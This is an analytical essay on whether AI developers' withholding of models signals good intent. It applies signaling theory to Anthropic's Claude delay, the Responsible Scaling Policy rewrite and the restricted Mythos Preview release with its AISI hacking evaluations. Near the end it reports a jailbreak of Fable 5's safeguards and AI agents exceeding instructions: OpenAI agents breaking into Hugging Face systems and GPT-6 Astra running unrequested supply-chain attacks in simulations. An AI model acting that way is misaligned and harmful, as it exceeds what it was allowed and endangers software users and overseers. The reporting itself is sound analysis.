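When Anthropic published its account in March 2023, many people who worried about AI were inclined to praise the company. ChatGPT had just set off the kind of race they feared, and Anthropic could have started it earlier but had not. One contributor to the forum discussion argued that Anthropic deserved "a fair bit of credit" because releasing Claude first would probably have brought it investment and publicity. That October, researchers at Georgetown University also praised the delay.

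Some readers had doubts from the start. One wanted to credit companies for acting against their own interests, but not to call an action good merely because a worse one was possible. If building powerful models is itself dangerous, a developer that builds one and keeps it private has still done something dangerous. These readers could accept all of Anthropic's account of 2022 and still think the company was making the AI race worse.

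The release of Claude 3 in 2024 divided people who had praised the delay, because they had valued it for different reasons. Some cared mainly about the time it had gained, which later events could not undo. Others had seen it as a sign that Anthropic would keep letting other companies move first, even when models were more dangerous and commercial pressure was greater. To them, Claude 3 looked like the end of the policy that had earned their trust.

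Anthropic's defenders could point out that the company had never planned to stay small or far behind. It wrote in 2023 that some safety methods work only on large models, and that some of the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Mann adds that without revenue and many users, Anthropic could not pay for its safety research or influence government policy. These are serious reasons to compete, but they applied equally in the summer of 2022. A successful Claude would have brought Anthropic money and influence then too, but Amodei decided that avoiding a race mattered more.

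## When does holding back a model show good intent?

Dario Amodei has asked people to judge Anthropic by its actions, giving the delay of Claude as the example. The theory of costly signals gives a fairly exact account of when withholding a model reveals a developer's motive. The sacrifice must be one that a less scrupulous developer would have found too great.

### Spence's job market

Michael Spence introduced signaling theory to economics in 1973, using the job market as his example. An employer can't observe how able an applicant is, and every applicant has a reason to claim high ability. A degree can distinguish the able applicants if they find it much easier to finish than others do. The others would have to work so hard for the degree that the better salary wouldn't be worth the effort, so they don't try. The employer can then rely on the degree as evidence of ability, even when its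 subject has nothing to do with the job.

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) distinguishes two versions of the idea. In Spence's, everyone gains equally from sending the signal, but some people give up less to send it. In the other, everyone gives up the same amount, but some people gain more. Either way, sending the signal must leave one type of person better off overall and the other worse off, in which case economists say that it separates the types.

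Withholding a model fits the version with equal costs. Two developers with the same model would give up the same revenue, but the one that cares about harm gets more in return. Let R be the revenue a developer forgoes by withholding, v the value it puts on the harm avoided, and b what it gains if people believe it is careful. It withholds when v + b is greater than R, or in other words when R − v is less than b. Withholding separates careful developers from careless ones only if

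R − v (careful) < b < R − v (careless).

Commey's inequality includes the benefit of a good reputation in profit. Writing that benefit separately, as b, makes it easier to see how the reward for looking careful can make withholding an unreliable sign of good intent. In these examples, the careful developer values the harm avoided at $90 million and the careless one at $10 million.

| R ($ million) | b ($ million) | Careful developer's R − v | Careless developer's R − v | Who withholds |
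|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 90 | Only the careful one |
| 20 | 30 | −70 | 10 | Both |
| 100 | 95 | 10 | 90 | Both |

The signal works in the first case, where the careful developer gains $20 million by withholding and the careless one would lose $60 million. It fails in the second case because withholding costs so little that anyone would do it for the reputation, and in the third because the reputation is so valuable that even the careless developer would withhold to get it. With b at 30, the signal works only if R is between 40 and 120. Above 120 the careful developer also releases the model, so a release does not prove carelessness.

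Even in the first case, the careful developer would release its model if it got no credit for waiting, because $90 million of avoided harm is less than $100 million of revenue. A developer that really is careful can therefore hold back a model only because it also wants to look careful. Evidence that a company enjoyed its good press does little to show that it was insincere.

The second and third cases fail in different ways because the reward, b, depends on what people believe. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, and that the reward shrinks in proportion to people's doubts. If everyone withholds, people can be only 50% sure that a developer who withholds is careful, so the reward halves. When R is 20, it falls from 30 to 15, which is still more than a careless developer's net cost of 10, so careless developers keep withholding. When b is 95, it would fall to 47.5, far below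 their net cost of 90, and most of them would give up. Imitation would break even if roughly one careless developer in 18 withheld, because people would then be about 95% sure that a developer who withholds is careful. A low cost therefore ruins the signal for good much more easily than a large reward, which would have to be above 180 to do so.

By this standard, withholding GPT-2 was a weak signal of good intent, because OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019. Google's delay in releasing its chatbots was also a weak signal if its managers feared for the brand, since that fear lowers R and may even make it negative. Withholding voice-cloning programs is a better signal, because ElevenLabs had shown that they could make money.

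The size of Anthropic's sacrifice in holding back Claude depends on how much revenue it expected, in the summer of 2022, to lose, not on what the market turned out to be worth. If its forecasts were as modest as those of OpenAI's staff for ChatGPT, the sacrifice was closer to the second case than it looks today.

### Announced and silent withholding

The model has only two types of developer, whereas people have attributed three motives to those who withhold models: caution, hype and competition. Bayes' rule gives a way to compare all three:

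P(motive | act) = P(act | motive) × P(motive) / P(act)

P(motive) is the probability an observer gives a motive before seeing the act, and P(act | motive) is the chance that a developer with that motive would act as this one did. P(act) is the overall chance of the act, and dividing by it makes the updated probabilities add up to one. The figures below are illustrations, not measurements. Each motive starts with a probability of one third. The chances in each row add up to less than one because a developer might also release the model.

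| Main motive | Chance of withholding with an announcement | Probability after an announcement | Chance of withholding silently | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| Hype | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Competition | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.40 |

With equal starting probabilities, each result is one chance divided by the total for its column. For example, the chances of an announcement add up to 1.2, so the result for caution is 0.5 / 1.2, or about 0.42.

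When a developer announces that it is withholding a model, caution and hype remain equally likely motives, because a cautious developer and one seeking attention are equally likely to announce it. Silence nearly rules out hype, since a model that nobody has heard of attracts no attention. But silence makes a competitive motive more likely, because a company protecting a lead also has reason to keep quiet, so the probability of caution rises only from 33% to 53%.

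The example also shows why an argument over an announced model is hard to end. Suppose a sceptic gives hype a probability of 50% and each of the other two motives 25%. The announcement raises the sceptic's probability for hype to 59%, but it also raises the probability for caution to 59% for an observer who started with caution at 50%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same act, and each is now more confident in a different motive. If the developer had withheld the model silently, the sceptic's probability for hype would have fallen to 12.5%.

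The result for silence depends heavily on the guess that competition leads to silence 30% of the time. If the true figure were 40%, caution and competition would tie at 47%.

### Four kinds of cost

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, which CSET published in October 2023. Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time. They wrote mainly for governments that need to judge what other states and private companies intend to do with AI, and took examples from military AI, the promotion of democratic values and the release of language models. They describe four ways a signal can be costly, and the last column of the table applies each to withholding a model.

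| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | An example from the paper | What it could mean for a withheld model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public commitment | Promising to test AI models | Promising not to release the model until it passes a stated test |
| Sunk costs | From the start | Building test facilities | Paying for outside tests before deciding on release |
| Installment costs | In the future | Continued checks on AI systems | Losing revenue for as long as the model stays private |
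| Reducible costs | At first, with a chance to recover the money later | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret | Developing safeguards that later improve the product |

Work that also improves the product is weaker evidence of good intent, because the developer can expect to earn back what it spends. So OpenAI's months of safety work on GPT-4 belong partly in the last row.

The paper gives two examples of companies going beyond public statements. One is the "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4, which describes the model's risks and what was done to reduce them. The other is Anthropic's delay of Claude, which the paper treats as an installment cost. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the paper as saying that the delay showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release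 appeared to spur. The paper adds that Anthropic accepted the loss of possible revenue to promote industry norms, not to win a larger market share later.

Claude's delay doesn't fit the paper's definition of a costly signal very well. CSET defines one as a statement or action whose sender will lose something by backing down. Anthropic had made no public promise about Claude in 2022, so it would have lost nothing in this way by releasing it. It lost revenue by continuing to wait, which is closer to Spence's idea. A signal also can't establish the motive the paper attributes to Anthropic. A large sacrifice can show that a company valued something more than the revenue, but that could have been industry norms, user safety or investors' good opinion.

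The contrast with ChatGPT is even weaker evidence about OpenAI. The value v depends on both how much a developer cares about harm and how much harm it expects. OpenAI could have cared as much as Anthropic did and released ChatGPT because it thought it was fairly harmless, or because it thought people would learn more from using it than from waiting. Releasing ChatGPT may have been a mistake, but we can't tell from the release alone whether OpenAI misjudged the danger or cared too little about it.

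### A signal that few people received

In 2022, hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew that it had a chatbot it was withholding. Rosenstock (2023) stresses in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a signal needs someone to receive it. Its meaning also depends on how its receivers use it. Regulators, customers and most rival developers heard about the delay only in March 2023, days before Anthropic launched Claude, so the delay could not have promoted any norm among them until then.

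Anthropic withheld Claude without telling the public, but a few people learned of it earlier. Branwen recalls understanding in October 2022 that Anthropic would let others release first, and some of the investors and recruits whose goodwill it needed reportedly understood this too.

Secrecy makes Anthropic's intent easier to judge afterwards. If a developer expects no credit, b is zero, and it will withhold a model only if v is greater than R. The careful developer in the first example would not have waited under those conditions. So if Anthropic really expected nobody to hear about the delay, it must have valued the harm avoided more than the revenue it expected to lose. The same delay, publicly announced, would support a weaker conclusion. But Anthropic may have expected to disclose the delay eventually, or to lose little revenue by waiting.

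However, the developer gave up nothing by telling people about the delay in 2023. Any developer with an old, unreleased model can say that it held the model back out of concern for the world, and a developer that shelved a model for being slow or dull has no reason to admit it.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that developers choose whether, how and through which channels to reveal an ability. Anthropic had options between a public announcement and silence. In the summer of 2022, it could have given a university or an auditor a dated statement of its reasons for waiting, to be opened after another company released a chatbot. Rivals would have learned nothing in the meantime, and people today would not have to rely on memories of those reasons.

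### Signals that anyone can fake

Suppose two companies publish the same ethical principles, one sincerely and the other to please customers and regulators. Rosenstock, of the University of Melbourne, argues that there is no way to tell them apart, because intentions "are not the sorts of things that can be detected". Even if the employees who write a company's principles are sincere, that doesn't show what the company will do when the principles become expensive to follow.

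She suggests looking for signals that are hard to fake, and uses animals to contrast them with signals that are easier to fake. A Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator may leap high into the air. A slow gazelle cannot do this, so the leap shows that the gazelle would be hard to catch. Poisonous frogs warn off predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have bright colours too, and the more harmless frogs that do, the less the colours protect the poisonous ones. Rosenstock argues that a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it have the same effect, since both keep the wrong sort of sender from using it.

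A developer can fairly easily fake the claim that a model is too risky to release. It can say this about a mediocre model, and outsiders won't find out as long as they can't try the model. Turning away revenue is harder to fake, but outsiders rarely know how much revenue the developer turned away.

A developer can also show that it has done some work. Wojtowicz and DeDeo borrow the idea of a proof of knowledge from computer science, in which someone proves that they know something by doing what they could not do otherwise. Honest people can always pass such a test, while dishonest people almost never can. Google's paper on Imagen comes close to such a proof, because its account of which people the image generator drew, and in which jobs, would have been hard to write without looking for bias. Unlike a vague warning, this account shows that Google had examined the model, though it doesn't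 show why Google withheld it.

A signal can also become less reliable when people reward it. Rosenstock cites the story of a British colonial government that paid a bounty for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. If investors and regulators reward developers for withholding models, more developers will withhold models to get the reward. They can do so without lying outright, because "withheld" is a vague term, and Rosenstock observes that sellers get away with small changes in vague terms more easily than with false weights. "Withheld" can describe a model kept inside the laboratory, one that 50 partners are testing, or one that the developer sells to large customers and calls restricted.

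She is more hopeful when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly. With Cailin O'Connor she modelled a game in which players who have cheated can apologise before the next round. Cooperation could develop despite false apologisers if apologies required a sacrifice or were hard to fake, but only if the same players met often enough and some were willing to risk trusting an apology. A handful of companies release most of the leading AI models, and do so several times a year, so people can compare what each company did when it had little to lose by waiting with what it did when it had more to lose.

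### Altman's objection

*Decoding Intentions* angered Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He met Toner to discuss it and then emailed colleagues that he had reprimanded her. The *New York Times* obtained the email, and The Daily Beast cited its reporting in *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. Altman thought the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work, though she later told the board that she wished she had worded parts of it differently.

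His objection is reasonable up to a point. A regulator could quote a director's published doubts against the company, and few companies would want a director to praise a competitor. But OpenAI's board controlled a non-profit organisation whose stated mission was to benefit humanity, and its members had duties beyond protecting the business. The quarrel also suggests that a reputation for caution had become valuable by late 2023. Altman probably would not have objected to a few pages in a policy paper unless he thought important people cared which company looked more careful.

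Altman then tried to have Toner removed. According to a *New Yorker* report summarised by The Decoder, he spoke to other directors one at a time, and when they compared notes, some concluded that he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. *Time* reported, citing two people familiar with the board's discussions, that he falsely told one director that another wanted Toner out immediately. A person familiar with Altman's view said he admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate anyone.

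The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, only weeks after the quarrel over the paper. The people involved have mostly said that he did not lose his job in a dispute about AI safety, although the timing made that easy to conclude. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports that Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* in December that the reason was a lack of trust. She also denied that the board had wanted to slow OpenAI's work. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes a longer account in which she accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her off the board. She said they were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him by then. *Time*'s sources likewise said that the episode was typical of the behaviour that led to the decision, but had not prompted it.

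Toner had an interest in presenting the dismissal as a matter of honesty, but there is evidence of older complaints. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos in which OpenAI employees collected alleged deceptions. One of those employees was Dario Amodei, who went on to run Anthropic, the company that Toner's paper praised.

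Branwen, quoted in Willison (2023), offers another explanation. The directors had been unable to agree on new members, and removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority to appoint allies. On this view, "a paper no one read" was only a pretext for removing her. The theory fits the narrow balance on a board of six, but it is an inference about Altman's intentions, and he may simply have been annoyed. Either way, the paper mattered to the crisis mainly because of how Altman reacted to it, not because of its argument about Claude.

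The crisis also tested one of OpenAI's own promises. By giving a non-profit board the power to dismiss its chief executive, the company had tied its hands in the sense that Toner and her colleagues describe. The board dismissed Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back in less than five days. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both lost theirs, later wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

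### Promises that a company can rewrite

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the safeguards a model needs to how dangerous the model is. Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

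A promise like this costs nothing on the day a company makes it. Suppose there is a chance q that keeping it will later become so expensive that the company would rather rewrite it, losing trust worth P. A careless company will make the promise whenever b is greater than q × P. If b is $30 million, q is 50% and P is $40 million, the expected cost is $20 million, so the careless company promises along with everyone else. P would have to be more than $60 million to deter it. These figures are invented, but they show why outsiders can't learn much from a pledge that a company can revise unless the penalty for revising it is heavy.

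The visible penalty for Anthropic was criticism. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios that all the laboratories give in to their incentives. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he calls Anthropic perhaps the most striking case because "they were the ones who always talk such a big game about safety". A company that had promised less would have escaped this criticism, so the pledge did expose Anthropic to some penalty, though not enough to make the company keep it.

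There is a serious case for the change. Rosenstock describes an argument by Askell and others that responsible development can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer everyone to be careful but loses out if it is careful alone. If a rival has an equally dangerous model, a company that pauses prevents little harm. In the first example, suppose a rival's release cuts the careful developer's v from 90 to 20. R − v is then 80, well above b, and the careful developer stops withholding. A careful company might therefore have rewritten the pledge as a careless one would, so the rewriting is weak evidence about which kind Anthropic is.

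It is better evidence about the original pledge. Competition was not a surprise in 2023, since ChatGPT had already started the race Anthropic says it had feared. If the company always meant to pause only while ahead, it could have said so then, and people would have trusted it somewhat less. The exception is also generous, because the company that wants to continue decides for itself whether its lead is significant. *What could be more topical on the EAF* outlines the argument of a critic who had complained that Anthropic never clearly explained how it would decide to stop.

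Anthropic had made an earlier change. In 2023 it had also promised to define each level of danger before it had a model at the level below. In May 2025 a critic pointed out that it was treating Claude Opus 4 as a third-level model without having publicly defined the fourth level. Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for fourth-level protection. That may have been true, but outsiders could not check it against a definition the company had not published.

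During the argument over Claude 3, one commentator suggested sorting companies' statements about holding back models into current intentions, commitments that extreme events might override, and solemn vows. A company gains most when people hear a vow, but loses least if it can later say it was describing an intention. A developer that wants to be believed can remove this ambiguity by stating in advance what would release it from the promise and letting someone else decide whether that has happened.

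Around the time Anthropic dropped the pledge, it was refusing to let the American military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Atlas Daily reports that the Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude. The refusal may have pleased employees and some customers, so it wasn't purely a sacrifice. But Anthropic kept refusing after a large customer had begun to punish it, when giving in would have cost it less. That is better evidence of intent than the pause pledge was, though it concerns how people may use Claude, not whether Anthropic would keep a dangerous model private.

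## Did outside testing settle the argument over models withheld for their hacking ability?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it considered the model dangerous. The model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. A British government institute tested it that same month and published the results. Neither GPT-2 in its first months nor the Claude of 2022 had faced such a check. The tests answered much of the question of how dangerous Mythos Preview was, and within weeks they also showed that its lead was short-lived, but they could not show why Anthropic had withheld it.

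### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, perhaps to people less committed to safety, and wanted defenders to repair their software first.

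The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them a total of up to $100 million of free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to release equally capable models once it had filters that could block their most dangerous output.

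The delay had a clearer purpose than OpenAI's delay of GPT-2. In 2019 the EFF objected that OpenAI had no vendor to warn, because the weakness was in society. Mythos Preview found flaws in particular programs, whose maintainers could patch them.

Anthropic also gave outsiders a way to check some of its claims later. For many of the flaws that nobody had patched yet, it published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code that can't be turned back into the original text. Once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them in April. The patches for other flaws are also evidence that those flaws were real, since maintainers don't usually patch software without a reason. But neither the hashes nor the patches show how much Anthropic's engineers helped the model, which Anthropic had claimed found nearly all the flaws without their help.

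Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, quickly revived the phrase from 2019, writing that Anthropic had decided the model was "too dangerous to release to the public". A photo caption in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, used nearly the same words in June. Anthropic's announcement doesn't contain them, but they were a fairer summary of its position than of OpenAI's in 2019, because OpenAI had said it was unsure about GPT-2, whereas Anthropic said the spread of such hacking abilities could have severe consequences.

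### What the institute found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos Preview. One of its tests was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second simulation involved industrial equipment. AISI published the first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and the later ones in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

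| Model | Results published in 2026 | 32-step attack completed | Industrial simulation completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 runs | No |
| Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 runs | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 runs | No |

No model had completed the 32-step attack before Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April. The difference was smaller on separate, simpler tasks, because Mythos Preview's advantage was in sustaining a long attack. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of the problems in one of the easier sets, broadly comparable to the other leading models.

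AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. This was a danger because many small businesses and public bodies probably have networks like that. But the simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that Mythos Preview "can't reliably" attack hardened networks. Headlines in 2019 had also misreported uncertainty as a finding, when they turned OpenAI's uncertainty into a claim of danger.

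Ten runs is also a very small sample. A model that succeeds in three of ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at the attack, a gap of three or more runs would still appear about a quarter of the time. Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* gives AISI's first count for GPT-5.5 as two successes in ten runs, and the later figure was three. The tests are good evidence that both models could sometimes take over such a network, but they don't reliably show which was better at it.

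Anthropic changed Mythos Preview without changing its name, and the newer version completed a simulation that the older one had failed to complete. A test result therefore applies to only one version of a model, and a developer that invites testers in once may be offering a rather different version a month later.

AISI's tests also did not directly address Anthropic's boldest claim. Taking over a simulated network is a different task from finding a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and the evidence for finding such flaws still came mainly from patches, hashes and reports by Anthropic's partners.

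### How long the lead lasted

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI published its first results for GPT-5.5. Willison (2026) noted the same day that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that, unlike Mythos, it was generally available. Anyone could therefore pay for roughly the ability that Anthropic was withholding, except for whatever OpenAI's safeguards blocked.

The defenders' head start was somewhat longer than 23 days, because many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic may also have kept a small lead in May, since only the newer version of its model had completed the industrial simulation. Even so, the delay was much shorter than the roughly six months that OpenAI kept a model the size of GPT-2 from the public.

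According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thought that hacking ability was increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. If so, a company that makes its model better at programming also makes it better at hacking, intentionally or not, and no developer could expect to keep such an ability to itself for long.

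Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, nevertheless predicted that "many other AI companies" would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. That is consistent with one rival already having such a model, and the announcement was mainly about companies that might release them without safeguards. The delay before such models can be downloaded matters more, because developers can't monitor downloaded models. AISI found that summer that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking tasks as hosted models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Counting from April, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and a joint British and American assessment found in July that Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, still trailed the leading American ones.

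The benefit of the head start depends on how many flaws the partners fixed with it. By June they had found more than 10,000 that they rated serious or critical, but Anthropic wrote that the slow part of the work was now checking flaws, reporting them and releasing patches. Someone who later finds the same flaw with another model can exploit it until the patch is out, so the number found overstates how much safer the software had become.

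### Was it marketing?

Sam Altman criticised "fear-based marketing" around restricted releases, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, citing Ars Technica. Schneier said the announcement came with a "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes", including one that the model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, sided with Anthropic, judging the risks "credible" and extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off.

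The evidence is mostly against the charge that Anthropic made up the danger. AISI had early access to the model and confirmed that it could do something no other model had done. A developer inventing a danger would have kept testers away. Anthropic also handled outside access better than OpenAI, which showed GPT-2 to reporters before showing it to sceptical researchers.

Altman had a stronger case against the impression that Mythos Preview was unique. Anthropic called its hacking skill "a leap", but AISI later judged that this skill was probably not "a breakthrough specific to one model", and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the best evidence of that. But OpenAI also restricted access to some of its work in this field, so if a restricted release is a form of advertising, both companies were doing it. Hart reported in *OpenAI’s new security model is for ‘critical cyber defenders’ only* that GPT-5.5-Cyber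 would go first to a select group, and Altman himself said the public would not get it.

Anthropic did gain from the publicity. It had just dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards fell short, and Glasswing let it look careful again while its model's abilities made news around the world. It may also have given up little revenue. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much to use as the model Anthropic put on general sale in June, so few ordinary customers may have been willing to pay for it. For this reason, the decision would be fairly weak evidence of good intent under the signalling model from the previous section, even though the danger was real.

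Governments responded by seeking their own evidence. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* observes that, despite the disagreement, they thought they needed independent verification, and that AISI's task was to establish what the model could do, not to judge Anthropic's motives. A person could therefore accept all of AISI's results and still think that Anthropic had welcomed the publicity. Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* left that possibility open when it predicted that rivals might copy the approach "whether sincere or not".

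### Did selective access favour large firms?

Selective access can be criticized for protecting large companies first, and the list of partners supports that criticism. It included several of the richest companies in the world. It also included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and could now use a tool that their smaller competitors could not get. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also offer the model to other participants through their own cloud services.

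Anthropic still had a good reason to choose large partners. When Microsoft or Apple repairs an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as water, power and healthcare, and estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people depend on them favours large ones, but probably does more good per partner than choosing at random.

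Glasswing did least for volunteers who maintain small but widely used programs, and for small organisations with old software of their own. Anthropic let open-source maintainers apply for access, but it donated only $4 million to open-source groups, compared with up to $100 million in free use for participants. Anthropic thought that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. Glasswing had about 200 participants in June, at most one in a thousand of that number. Commey's worry that withholding delays ordinary defenders more than determined attackers therefore applied to nearly everyone outside the programme.

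This became less of a problem after 6 October, when Anthropic replaced the single list of partners with three tiers of access. Security teams could apply for the tier that matched their work. A small security firm might now qualify, although Anthropic still decided who did.

### Fable 5's release, suspension and return

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that releasing this level of ability to everyone would take highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet developed and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but had more safeguards. When a user asked about a sensitive hacking topic, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners.

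Anthropic's change of position within a week looks suspicious, and it is fair to ask what it had learned in that time. The two positions are easier to reconcile given that Anthropic had first called for safeguards both strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise. Many users complained that they blocked too much, as Anthropic admitted. Blocking too much makes the product worse, so it is modest evidence that Anthropic was not simply hurrying to sell. But Anthropic had been testing these safeguards for weeks before the launch, so on 2 June it could have mentioned that a release was close.

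According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export-control order from the American government on 12 June, three days after the launch. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The order gave no specific details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

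Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic reported that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has some weakness of this kind, so no company could release a new model if one such jailbreak were grounds for a recall. Its testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, though it expected someone eventually would.

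These arguments are reasonable if the facts are as Anthropic described them, but the government's evidence was not public and Anthropic wanted its product back. Its position was also awkward, because in April it had urged people to take its models' hacking ability very seriously, and in June it argued that an official had overreacted to that ability. Anthropic can defend both statements, since the first was about a model without filters and the second was about a model with them. But its claim that rivals' models can already do the same also gives critics an argument against withholding Mythos.

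Anthropic says Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it could switch the model off for all of them on the day it received the order. Shevlane presents a developer's ability to recall a model as a reason for hosted access, but the developer's government can use that ability too.

Anthropic later put Fable 5 back on sale. It also restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By early September it had released a successor to each model.

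### OpenAI's Astra models and Meta's Muse

By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Zhang had expected that a model crossing a high threshold might not be released to the public at all. OpenAI instead started with a limited group of companies in its security programme, Daybreak, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reported.

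OpenAI withheld the ability it was worried about. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version would help with defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but refused to write attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* promised the most advanced security work to a group of testers first and to more defenders later. Anthropic had made much the same arrangement with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only after keeping its whole model private for two months, a step OpenAI skipped. By September the companies had more experience with such filters, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI cared less. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 only days earlier, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason not to wait.

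Filters that refuse dangerous requests guard against people who misuse a model but do less about a model that goes beyond its instructions, which by autumn had become an equally serious worry. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web gives the rate with OpenAI's filters switched off as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

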